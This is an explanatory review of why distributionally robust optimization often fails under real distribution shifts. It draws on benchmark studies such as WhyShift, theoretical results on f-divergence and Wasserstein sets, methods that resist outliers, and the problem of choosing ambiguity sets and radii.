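The $R^2$ column matters to anyone who must choose a model before seeing target data. In the two pairs where changes in the inputs account for most of the drop, the model that did best on the source was usually also good on the target. In the accident data, accuracy in California barely predicted accuracy in Oregon. Earlier work on images had found a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy, and Liu and colleagues argue that it fails when concept shift is strong.

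A drop in accuracy can also overstate what a better model could recover. People under 25 rarely earn over $50,000, so predicting their incomes is easy, and part of the 11.2-point drop probably occurs because older people's incomes are harder to predict for any model. Liu and colleagues therefore also use relative regret, which compares the model's error on the target with the lowest error that a model of the same type could achieve there:

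$$\frac{\text{target error of the model trained on the source}}{\text{lowest achievable target error}} - 1.$$

If the model has an error of 30% and the best possible is 20%, relative regret is 50%.

Regret was small on several datasets that researchers often use to test performance across demographic groups, including Adult and COMPAS. The models were trained on the largest group, such as white men, and tested on the smallest, such as non-white women. The small regret suggests that the relation between inputs and labels is much the same in these groups. Experiments on such data can therefore show how DRO handles a new mix of groups, but they are a poor test of how it handles concept shift.

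### English in Puerto Rico

The income model's accuracy fell 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, nearly all of it because of concept shift. To find out where the relation between the features and income had changed, Liu and colleagues trained a separate income model on each place's data, weighting both datasets towards the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

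Jobs like these depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The dataset had no variable for language, so Liu and colleagues added one for English proficiency from the original census survey. The accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. (The drops calculated from the reported accuracies are slightly smaller, at 9.6 and 1.8 points.) Target accuracy improved for all 22 methods in the benchmark, including the DRO methods.

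The new variable turns most of the concept shift into a change in inputs, as happened when the clinic recorded where patients live. A model trained in California can handle that change because California also has residents who speak little English.

The same variable, English proficiency, gave no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, so it isn't the main reason incomes there differ from those in California. Which variable helps depends on the target, and the researchers used labelled data from Puerto Rico to help identify English proficiency.

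The same analysis can guide the collection of new data. Liu and colleagues compared adding 250 random Puerto Rican cases to the training data with adding 250 from the part of the population that the tree had identified, and the targeted cases improved accuracy more. The researchers call the case study a vignette and not a rigorous analysis, which seems right, since it rests on one source, one main target and a plausible explanation about language.

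### Does the kind of shift predict DRO's results?

Liu and colleagues found DRO competitive on three of the seven pairs. Changed inputs account for most of the drop in one of these, younger to older, while concept shift dominates the other two, Mississippi to Hawaii and New York to Bogotá. DRO did poorly on the other three pairs dominated by concept shift and on public insurance between 2010 and 2017, where the drop also comes mostly from changed inputs. If DRO failed simply because most real shifts are concept shifts, it should do well when mostly the inputs change and badly under concept shift. Seven pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show no sign of that one.

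Part of the reason is that "concept shift" doesn't say whether the target lies in a given ambiguity set. Consider two shifts at a clinic where the model calls every patient healthy:

- Every patient's chance of disease rises from 20% to 30%. The largest density ratio is 1.5 and the chi-square divergence is about 0.06, so even a fairly small reweighting set contains the target.
- One patient in ten belongs to a type that was always healthy in the source and is now always ill. No reweighting set contains the target, whatever its size.

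Both shifts raise the error by 10 points, and the decomposition attributes the whole increase to concept shift. Checking whether DRO's guarantee applied in Hawaii or Bogotá requires the largest ratio or the divergence between source and target, but WhyShift reports how much accuracy the models lost instead.

The five DRO methods in the benchmark also used different sets. Two reweighted individual cases, one with a limit on the ratio and the other with a limit on the chi-square divergence, and two more were outlier-resistant versions of these. The fifth was group DRO, which grouped census data by sex and traffic data by hour of the day. A set that varies only the proportions of men and women does not include the shift to Puerto Rico's labour market or to an older population in California. The sets that reweight individual cases can include the shift from younger to older people, because it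 at most quadruples the share of any age group. The paper discusses the five methods together, so it is harder to see whether those with suitable sets did better.

Model type also confounds the comparison with other methods. The DRO methods trained neural networks, while many of the others used XGBoost or other ensembles of decision trees, which did well in six of the seven settings. When DRO does worse than XGBoost, the cause may be the network rather than the objective. The fair comparison is with the same network trained by ERM. Tree methods lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the others did, so their higher accuracy on the target may come from fitting the source better.

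One comparison in the benchmark does keep the type of model fixed. Several methods that rebalance the training data, for example by sampling each group or label equally often, used XGBoost as their base but showed no clear improvement over plain XGBoost. These aren't DRO methods, but equal sampling gave gains close to those of group DRO in the earlier experiments on birds and celebrity photographs. The lack of a clear gain here suggests that the main change wasn't in the mix of these groups and labels.

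How settings were chosen also mattered. Liu and colleagues normally chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out source data. For Puerto Rico, they also tried choosing by performance on the worst subgroup or by the smallest gap between subgroups, still on source data, but this made no significant difference. Choosing with labelled data from Puerto Rico notably improved the DRO methods. Some of the DRO models they had trained were therefore well suited to Puerto Rico, but they could not identify those models from the source data.

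A November 2024 revision of the paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers five datasets and 60,000 configurations of DRO and other methods. Concept shift is still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the type of model and the choice of settings affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius does.

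That conclusion doesn't rule out mismatch as an explanation. If none of the uncertainty sets fits the shift well, switching between them will make little difference. The large effect of model type partly reflects general accuracy, since a better model does better almost everywhere. The evidence would count against mismatch if a set fit a measured shift and still brought no gain over ERM with the same type of model.

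### Worst-case distributions and real states

In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Hongseok Namkoong examines the distribution that the adversary picks on the census data. DRO trained on California produces a worst-case distribution that is a reweighted version of the Californian data. Logistic regression models trained on real states have low accuracy on this distribution, even the model trained on California. Namkoong concludes that the worst case "does not match real targets".

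As at the clinic, an adversary who can reweight individuals puts more weight on the cases that the model gets wrong. Here these are people whose incomes are surprising given their age, education and job. A real state has its own economy, but those variables still predict income there fairly well.

Despite this mismatch, the bound on the loss still holds for Louisiana if the set contains it, and a set can contain Louisiana even if its worst member is very different. But training minimizes the loss on that worst member, which doesn't correspond to any real population, and this makes the model less accurate on ordinary populations.

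In a further experiment, the researchers took the worst-case distribution from DRO with a Kullback-Leibler ball and trained tree models on it to predict public insurance. Accuracy on the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy across the targets fell a lot. An agency that must serve every state might accept that trade-off, but the talk also reports that DRO is unreliable across tasks even for the worst state. The adversary also probably chose its distribution to hurt a different type of model, in which case the trees trained on it aren't the ones DRO would have picked.

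In a talk, Namkoong criticizes the way researchers choose ambiguity sets, which he says is mainly for mathematical convenience. He is more positive about cases where the real shift is simple to describe, such as a changing mix of demographic groups.

### Replication studies

Evidence from outside machine learning suggests that concept shift, though common, may have a predictable size. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyse 680 studies at 65 sites to examine whether results from one site can predict the result at another. The studies come from large replication projects, in which many teams repeat the same experiments.

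The usual approach is to reweight the participants at one site until their recorded characteristics match those at the other, which assumes that the sites differ only in their mix of characteristics. In the replication data, a gap still remains between the reweighted result and the result observed at the other site. That gap is due to concept shift, which the paper calls conditional shift.

Jin and colleagues measure both kinds of shift on a standardized scale and find that the conditional shift is mostly no larger than the covariate shift. This is compatible with WhyShift's finding that conditional shift dominates, because WhyShift measures lost accuracy, and shifts of the same standardized size can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

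Suppose the recorded characteristics explain 10% of the variance in an outcome and unrecorded factors explain the other 90%. If each part shifts by 0.2 of its own standard deviation, the recorded part moves the average outcome by $0.2 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.06$ standard deviations and the unrecorded part moves it by $0.2 \times \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.19$, about three times as much. Both findings can therefore be true, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that this explains them.

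The result matters for DRO because its worst-case set must include every concept shift up to some limit, even the most harmful. In the replication data, worst-case intervals were too wide to be very useful because the real shifts were seldom that harmful. Anyone who can observe the target's inputs but not its labels might use the covariate shift to gauge how much concept shift to expect.

How far this carries over is uncertain. Teams in a replication project follow the same protocol and measure the same things, so their sites probably differ less than the labour markets of California and Puerto Rico do. The teams also estimate an average effect, which can stay stable while predictions for individuals go wrong.

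### Shifts between image datasets

Unlike census records, photographs usually get their labels from people looking at them, so the pixels contain most of what determines the label. Liu and colleagues argue that strong concept shift is therefore less likely in images, unless the labels are very noisy. If concept shift were DRO's only difficulty, robust training should work well on new image datasets.

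That doesn't seem to happen. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet V2 is a second test set that researchers collected to match the original. Models do much worse on it than on the original. According to Namkoong, only larger training datasets have made models more robust to natural shifts like this one, and changes to the training algorithm have not. He makes this claim on a slide, about algorithms in general, and doesn't give separate figures for models trained on small alterations of their inputs.

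The claim fits the earlier analysis of pixel distance, since a photograph of another dog in another garden isn't a small alteration of any training photograph. A larger training set can help because it adds new kinds of photograph.

In the online-comments task from the *WILDS* benchmark, only the proportions of known groups change. Yang and co-authors found that group DRO scored 6.9 points higher than ERM on this task when its groups combined attribute and label. The benchmark's satellite-image task trains on images from before 2013 and tests on images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that methods designed for robustness gave no meaningful gain over ERM on that task. The theory predicts this difference, but the two results come from different studies of different methods, so they support it only weakly.

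Cai and colleagues used the satellite task to find out why one such method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), fails. DANN learns features that predict the label but make source and target images hard to tell apart. The decomposition works on learned features as well as raw inputs, so they applied it to the features of DANN and of a model trained by ERM.

For the ERM model, most of the lost accuracy came from changes in the distribution of features. DANN reduced this loss, as intended, but it lost much more accuracy than the ERM model did to changes in how the label depends on the features, and it was no more accurate on the target overall. If two kinds of land use look different in old and new images, forcing the features to match can merge cases that need different labels.

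With the same pixels and labels, one model was affected mainly by covariate shift and the other mainly by concept shift. Likewise, a DRO set that allows only the distribution of learned features to change may contain the target distribution when the features come from one network but not when they come from another.

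## Why training can fail when the set covers the shift

Even when the ambiguity set contains the target distribution, the guarantee only puts an upper limit on the DRO model's loss there, and the ERM model may do better.

With the clinic's limit of 30% rural patients, DRO picked a model with an error of 15% on rural patients and 8% on the rest, over ERM's model, with errors of 30% and 5%. If the rural share rises from 10% to only 15%, the DRO model's overall error is 9.05%, compared with 8.75% for the ERM model. The DRO model is better only when the rural share is above $3/18 \approx 17\%$. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026), which uses DRO to train optimization algorithms, likewise notes that neither of its two bounds implies that its method beats the baselines, so it relies on experiments to show that.

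DRO doing 0.3 points worse under a mild shift matters little. A more worrying case is a large shift that the uncertainty set contains, where DRO still doesn't find a better model.

### When worst-case error ranks models like ordinary error

Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen in classification with f-divergence balls. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the model has an error rate of $p$ on the source. The adversary can only add weight to errors, and it gains nothing by weighting one error more than another. If it replaces the weights on all errors by their average, the total weight on errors stays the same, and the divergence can't increase because $f$ is convex. So it can multiply every error by the same weight $w_1$ and every correct case by $w_0$, which gives

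$$\text{worst-case error} = \max_{w_0,\,w_1 \ge 0}\ p\,w_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p f(w_1) + (1-p) f(w_0) \le r,\quad p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_0 = 1.$$

The worst-case error depends on the model only through its ordinary error $p$. When $p is larger, the adversary needs a smaller multiplier to reach a given worst-case error, and can use the rest of the radius to push the error higher. Of two models, the one with the lower $p$ therefore also has the lower worst-case error, as long as that worst-case error is below 1. If it equals 1, every model with a larger $p$ also has a worst-case error of 1, so the objective has the same value for all of them.

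This is why DRO kept the ERM model when the adversary could reweight individual patients, even though the alternative makes fewer errors at a clinic with 40% rural patients. DRO would not select the alternative at any radius, because the alternative has higher error on the source. For the same reason, choosing training settings by worst-case error is equivalent to choosing them by ordinary error.

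Training usually minimizes a smoother surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, and Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first assumes that the source distribution is known, the model can represent any function, $f$ is differentiable, and the loss belongs to a common class that treats the labels symmetrically. Under these assumptions, DRO makes the best prediction for the source at every input that has weight under the worst-case distribution.

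Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain record are ill, and a model trained with DRO predicts "ill" for everyone with that record. This prediction could be optimal only if the adversary had given the ill patients enough weight to make them the majority. But a model that predicts "ill" has a higher loss on the healthy patients than on the ill ones, so the adversary could raise the average loss by moving weight back to the healthy patients.

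The second result applies to finite data and limited models with a single numerical output, as in binary classification. If small changes to the parameters can't improve the DRO objective to first order, they also can't improve the ERM objective with a steeper loss, which penalizes very wrong predictions more heavily. DRO over individual cases is thus closely related to ordinary training with a loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

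Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO ends up with a classifier fitted to the training distribution, but the theorem doesn't establish this for limited models trained on a surrogate loss. A linear classifier often can't do well on every group, and a steeper loss may shift its boundary in favour of a group with high losses.

### Reweighting categories instead of cases

Hu and colleagues address this by letting the adversary change only the proportions of certain categories, which they call latent categories. The user has to supply them, for example by grouping the data by label, place or time of collection. As in group DRO, the distribution within each category stays fixed, but an f-divergence limits how much the proportions can change. The worst-case error then depends on how a model's errors are spread over the categories, so the ranking result no longer applies.

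They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5 and 50 random train-test splits. On four of the datasets, they also merged some of the original classes into larger ones and treated the originals as subcategories whose frequencies could change. The table shows the error on the original mix of subcategories, then the error on the worst mix within the radius.

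| Dataset | ERM | DRO over individual cases | DRO over subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 19.0%, 35.6% | 20.6%, 37.8% | 23.3%, 31.1% |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 36.4%, 62.1% | 44.2%, 66.2% | 40.7%, 50.5% |
| Letter (printed letters) | 17.5%, 52.1% | 28.0%, 60.1% | 34.2%, 43.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13.3%, 22.6% | 13.7%, 23.2% | 17.3%, 19.9% |

Both DRO sets contain these shifts, because reweighting a category is one way of reweighting its members. Yet DRO over individual cases did worse than ERM on all four datasets, even in the worst mix. When the categories were the labels, DRO over categories beat ERM in the worst mix on seven of the eight datasets and matched it on the eighth, while DRO over individual cases beat ERM on only two.

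The census and traffic comparisons lacked this kind of evidence, in which the set covers the shift and the type of model is the same. It shows that a set can fail even when it includes the target. The test gives DRO over categories an advantage, because that method trained with the same categories and radius that the evaluation used. Its protection also came with higher error on the original mix for some datasets, and on Letter that error almost doubled.

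Poor optimization probably doesn't explain these results. When Hu and colleagues evaluated the models with the surrogate loss, each method did best on the objective it had minimized. DRO over individual cases achieved the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, but this did not lead to fewer errors.

### Models that fit every training case

A narrower set doesn't help if the model already fits all the training data. If every training loss $\ell_i$ is zero, then

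$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i = 0 \quad \text{for all weights } q_i,$$

so the worst-case training loss is zero too, whether the adversary reweights cases or groups. The model may still make many errors on new cases from a rare group. The worst case over the training data then says little about the worst case around the source distribution.

A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, so the weights on the training examples might still influence which fit it reaches. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that in several settings these weights have no such influence. Their results cover methods that minimize a weighted average of the training losses, with weights that can change at every step. These methods include group DRO and DRO over reweightings of the training data, but usually not Wasserstein DRO,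 which alters the examples themselves.

The simplest setting is linear regression with more parameters than training cases. Suppose there are two cases with inputs $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, and both labels are 3. Training starts from zero, and every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each input to the parameters, so they always have the form $\theta = a x_1 + b x_2$. To fit both labels, $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

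$$2a + b = 3, \qquad a + 2b = 3.$$

The only solution is $a = b = 1$. The weights affect the path training takes, but they don't appear in these equations, so they can't change where it ends.

In general, the argument requires linearly independent inputs and a training error that goes to zero, which happens if the learning rate is small enough and the weight on each case converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. For a network of width $m$, the predictions of the reweighted and ERM models eventually differ by at most order $m^{-1/4}$ at any given test point.

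A penalty on moving the parameters away from their starting values can separate the two models, but only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the penalized model's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the limit of very wide networks. This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where group DRO did much better with a strong penalty or early stopping. Zhai and colleagues also trained a linear model on six images of digits using ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO. The three methods reached the same parameters with no penalty or a small one, but not with a penalty 100 times as large as the small one.

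Classification with the logistic loss needs a different argument, because this loss never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. For a linear model that can separate the training data, the direction of the parameters approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training cases. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights don't affect this boundary. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the copies are no closer to the boundary than the original.

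The classification theorem requires every weight to stay above some positive level. Bounded-ratio DRO can give zero weight to cases outside the fraction with the highest loss, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss instead of the size of the model. If a case is on the correct side of the boundary with a large margin $m$, its logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying by a weight $w$ gives

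$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6, a reduction that becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss falls like $1/m$ instead, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin is.

For linear classifiers, they prove that the weights then do change the final boundary. In their theoretical example of label shift, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8, while the error with the new loss and suitable weights goes to zero as the sample grows. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% compared with a reweighted standard loss. These experiments show that reweighting can work in models that fit all the training data, but they used fixed weights, so they don't test how DRO chooses weights.

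The theorems in the paper by Zhai and colleagues are narrower than its title. They concern linear or very wide models trained for a long time without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that with early stopping, existing methods can beat ERM on some easier tasks, but they also cite benchmark studies that found no significant gain in real applications. In the doctoral thesis *Contextures* (2025), Zhai still concludes that reweighting samples usually doesn't work as expected. That isn't independent evidence, since the thesis builds on the same theorems and on Zhai's earlier work on outliers.

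### Mislabelled cases and outliers

Mislabelled cases tend to have high losses, so an adversary that reweights individual cases gives them extra weight. Suppose 2% of the clinic's records have the wrong diagnosis and the model predicts the correct one. If these records have the highest losses, they make up 20% of the highest-loss tenth, which is what bounded-ratio DRO trains on when $\alpha = 0.1$. A model can reduce its loss on the mislabelled records only by learning the wrong diagnoses.

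*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting who will commit another crime. Bounded-ratio and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse and became unstable again.

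The label-flipping test is the more convincing of the two, because the other test removes the fifth of cases that ERM fits worst. Those cases include many people whose outcomes were recorded correctly but were hard to predict, so removing them makes the whole task easier. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the removal procedure may drop some normal cases and miss some outliers. They also point out that the DRO losses fell steadily while accuracy jumped around, so they don't think poor optimization caused the instability.

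Their method, DORO, sorts the cases in each batch of training data by loss, discards the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. It repeats this for every batch, so a case discarded at one point can count again later. The table shows accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
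| Bounded-ratio DRO | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| Bounded-ratio DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO, which discards the highest losses, helped most with bounded-ratio DRO on CelebA, where it also raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. On COMPAS, it beat ERM by less than half a point. In Zhai and colleagues' table, it lowered chi-square DRO's average accuracy on CelebA from 83.9% to 82.2%, although they write that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy over DRO. All the methods relied on group labels in the validation data to choose the best model.

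On CelebA, both versions of ordinary DRO beat ERM by more than 12 points without using groups in training, which supports the narrower reading of Hu and colleagues' second surrogate-loss result. With limited models and real training procedures, DRO over individual cases can find a different model from ERM's that does better on the worst group.

The best set on CelebA was also too small to contain the smallest group. That group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a bounded-ratio set contains it only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.008. All the methods did best at a much larger $\alpha$, around 0.25 for both versions of DORO. Covering the group would have meant training on less than 1% of the data at a time, with a higher concentration of outliers.

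A mislabelled case and a case from a rare group that the model handles badly can both have a high loss, so DORO can't separate them by loss alone. If it discards 0.5% of the clinic's records, it may discard the records of every patient with a condition that affects 1 in 10,000. In one experiment on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and fell when DORO discarded more.

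Outliers cause a different problem for Wasserstein sets. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) explains that outliers move the training data away from the clean source distribution, so the ball needs a large radius just to contain that distribution. At the clinic, if 1% of blood-pressure readings were wrong by 50 standard deviations, the ball would need as large a radius as it needs to cover the entire recalibration.

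*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* applies robust estimation to the corrupted training data and uses the Wasserstein ball only for later shifts from the clean distribution, so the radius doesn't have to account for both. For a class of models with convex Lipschitz losses, the error in estimating the clean DRO objective is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the data. Reducing that share from 4% to 1% would halve the bound.

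### Telling the causes apart

A disappointing result from DRO can therefore have at least four causes, which call for different remedies. The table lists an observation that would point to each cause.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The target is outside the set | The measured shift exceeds the set's limits, or the model's target loss is clearly above its worst-case value |
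| The set is too wide | A narrower set that still contains the target gives a better model |
| The objective changes nothing | DRO and ERM give nearly the same predictions, or rank the candidate models in the same order |
| Optimization or the data are at fault | The ERM model has a lower worst-case training loss than the DRO model, or the most heavily weighted cases turn out to have wrong labels |

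Several of these checks need no data from the target. If the ERM model has a lower worst-case training loss than the DRO model, the DRO training procedure didn't minimize its objective, and the result is weak evidence about the set. If both models fit nearly every training case, one can retrain both with early stopping or a stronger penalty and see whether they then perform differently.

The first cause is harder to check without labelled target data. If the target loss exceeds the worst-case value by more than sampling error can explain, the target is outside the set, but a lower loss doesn't show that the target is inside.

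The causes can also occur together. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the adversary over individual cases with one over categories improved results on the worst mix in all 12 comparisons, which suggests the original set was too wide. On COMPAS, either a wide set or bad labels would lead DRO to put weight on people with surprising outcomes. Checking a sample of the most heavily weighted records against their original sources would help separate the two causes. If most of the labels are wrong, the remedy is to correct them or use a method like DORO. If they are right, these people were hard to predict, and the adversary needs tighter limits.

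## Whether choosing the set assumes the answer

Anyone can make a model "robust" by choosing a suitable ambiguity set. If the set contains a single distribution $R$, then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q' \in \{R\}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell]\ =\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}[\ell],$$

and DRO is just ordinary optimization for $R$. Rahimian and Mehrotra note this for a set that contains only the true distribution, but it holds for any $R$. Every model that is optimal under some distribution is therefore the robust choice for some set. At the clinic, the model with errors of 5% on urban patients and 30% on rural ones is the robust choice if the set contains only a population with 10% rural patients. The model with errors of 8% and 15% is the robust choice if the set contains only a population with 50%. The word "robust" doesn't favour either model until someone gives a reason for the set.

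Larger sets can have the same effect. Both models do worse on rural patients, so if the set contains every mixture with up to 30% rural patients, the worst case for both is the mixture with 30%. DRO then picks the model that ordinary training would pick for that population. More generally, if the loss and the set are convex and some technical conditions hold, the minimax theorem gives a distribution $Q^*$ in the set under which no other candidate model has a lower expected loss than the DRO model. By choosing the set, the designer has in effect chosen $Q^*$, usually without knowing what it looks like. In anchor regression, changing one parameter of the set can make the "robust" estimator partialling out, least squares or instrumental variables.

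Namkoong objects to choosing sets for mathematical convenience and calls the choice of set "arbitrary", with its details "left to the modeler". For example, a Wasserstein ball's penalty on large coefficients is easy to compute but has nothing to do with how hospitals differ. According to *Week 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides on distribution shift, DRO relies on the hope that the worst-case distribution captures real shifts. The guarantee doesn't require this, but the model's performance on a real target may depend on it, as the Californian example showed.

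Some assumption about the shift is unavoidable, though. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They give no proof, but the earlier example of two targets with the same inputs and opposite labels shows why this is true. ERM doesn't avoid the problem, because it is DRO with a set that contains only the training distribution. So a more useful criticism is that designers rarely defend their assumption, and that calling the result "robust" hides it.

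Sutter and colleagues propose starting from what is known about the target distribution. In their example, a heart-disease study includes too many older men, but the researchers know the general population's average age is between 40 and 45. The method picks the distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the source among all those with an average age in that range. If a clinic knows that 40–60% of its future patients will be rural, the method reweights the source to 40% rural and leaves the distributions within the rural and non-rural groups unchanged.

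They also prove that this method can produce any target within the source's support, given a suitable fact about it. The fact that their proof uses is the target's average value of

$$\log \frac{dQ}{dP}(x,y),$$

the logarithm of the density ratio. But anyone who can write down this function already knows how common every case is in the target relative to the source. The theorem shows that the framework is flexible, and it is also a very clean example of circularity, since the designer has to supply the whole shift.

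Supplying the whole shift is sometimes legitimate. Sutter and colleagues apply the result to estimating the long-run cost of a new decision rule from records made under an old one. Someone who knows both rules and how each action changes the state of the system can calculate the density ratio. A hospital that wants to use its model elsewhere has no formula for calculating that ratio.

### What a set adds to a forecast

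One reply to the charge is that choosing a set requires a weaker assumption than making a forecast. Suppose the clinic has a third model, with an error of 20% on urban patients and 5% on rural ones. A planner who forecasts that 80% of patients will be rural would choose this model and expect an error of 8%. If the rural share stays at 10%, the error is 18.5%. DRO over all mixtures instead picks the model with errors of 8% on urban patients and 15% on rural ones. Its overall error is 13.6% if the forecast is right, which is 5.6 points higher than the third model's, but 8.7% if the share stays at 10%, which is 9.8 points lower.

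The planner also doesn't have to say how likely each mixture is, which helps when, for example, nobody knows whether a takeover of a country practice will go ahead.

But a set that leaves one quantity open can still fix others exactly. The set of all mixtures allows any rural share, but it holds the age mix within the rural group, the symptoms of each disease and the rules for diagnosis at their old values. Those assumptions are as specific as any forecast and can be wrong in the same way. The designer could relax them too, but that would raise the worst-case error, as enlarging the set usually does.

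### Calibrating the radius

The designer might hope to let the data choose the radius, and many theorems do give a formula for it. Sutter and colleagues are unusually clear about what such a formula covers, because they handle the shift and the sampling error separately. After reweighting the training data to match what they know about the target, they add a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $r$ to allow for the finite sample. If there are $K$ possible cases and $N$ training cases, the chance that the DRO model's loss on the reweighted source exceeds its worst-case value is at most

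$$(N+1)^K\, e^{-rN}.$$

Suppose the clinic records only whether a patient is urban or rural and ill or healthy, so $K = 4$. To keep this chance below 5%, the radius has to be about 0.031 with 1,000 patients and 0.0005 with 100,000. The shift from 10% to 40% rural patients has a divergence of 0.23, measured in the direction this ball uses, regardless of how many patients are on record. A ball of either radius around the original source would not contain the shifted distribution.

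The formula also cannot show whether the designer's assumption about the target is correct. If the rural share turns out to be 70%, or if the new rural patients are much older than the previous ones, the probability bound still holds for the reweighted source, but that source no longer matches the target population.

*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) also learns the shape of the set from data. It uses a transport cost such as $\|L^\top(z - z')\|^2$, where the matrix $L$ weights the directions in which probability can move. Training looks for the $L$ that gives the lowest worst-case loss while keeping the true distribution inside the set with high probability. Because the true distribution is unknown, the method resamples the training data with replacement and measures how far the new datasets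 are from the original.

In one experiment, Ohnemus and colleagues chose portfolios of three assets for 50 return distributions, with ten datasets from each. On average, training the cost improved both the worst-case loss and the loss under the true distribution, and the gains were larger with less data. They acknowledge that they have no proof that the trained ball contains the true distribution as often as it should, although it usually did in their experiments.

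When training omitted the coverage condition, the ball could shrink so much that it excluded the true distribution. This is expected when the set is chosen to lower the worst-case loss, since the easiest way to do that is to leave out the distributions that cause high losses. Only the resampled data prevented the ball from excluding the true distribution.

Resampling old data can't keep the choice of set from assuming the answer about a future shift. In the portfolio problem, training penalized moving probability towards low returns more heavily, which removed distributions with many low returns from the set. That is reasonable if the data show that such distributions are unlikely to have produced the sample. But if the investor is worried about a future crash, it removes the shift that the set should contain. One could replace the resampled datasets with data from earlier crashes or other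 markets, but the method would then depend on how well those data represent the next crash.

### Knowing the size or the direction of a shift

Suppose someone does know part of the answer, such as how far the target will be from the source, or in which direction it will move. Li and colleagues ask how much this helps DRO, and compare it with robust satisficing, where the user sets an acceptable loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. Apart from terms that don't depend on the radius, their bound for DRO was the loss's Lipschitz constant $L$ times the distance from the set to the target, plus a penalty for the radius. For robust satisficing they prove

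$$\text{excess loss under } Q\ \le\ k_\tau \cdot W_1(P,Q)\ +\ \varepsilon\ +\ \text{terms that do not depend on } \tau.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest achievable training loss, and $k_\tau$ is the rate at which the loss may rise with distance from the training data. A larger $\tau$ allows a smaller $k_\tau$, which is never above $L$. So DRO reduces how much of the distance counts, while robust satisficing reduces the rate at which the loss may rise with distance.

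In the earlier example, the data always equal 1 in the source and the loss is $|1 - \theta z|$, so ERM and DRO with a radius of 0.5 both choose $\theta = 1$. If the data always equal 3 in the target, that choice has a loss of 2. Robust satisficing with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ chooses $\theta = 0.6$ and has a loss of 0.8 in the target, but its loss is 0.4 if no shift occurs. The bound for robust satisficing at this target is 1.6. The bound for DRO is 2, the same as for ERM, because every reduction in the distance adds an equal amount to the penalty.

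If the size of the shift is known exactly, that size is the natural radius for DRO, and the distance term disappears. To give robust satisficing the same information, Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to the ERM model's worst loss within that radius. Under some regularity conditions, DRO's bound is then lower than robust satisficing's by at least $k_\tau r$, apart from sampling error.

They tested this on a shop that orders two products before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. They moved the average demand by a known distance in 500 random directions. DRO generally had a lower cost than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall and got worse as the shifts grew. DRO's advantage over ERM came mostly from shifts that raised demand for the second product, because DRO had ordered more of that product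 to avoid its more expensive shortages.

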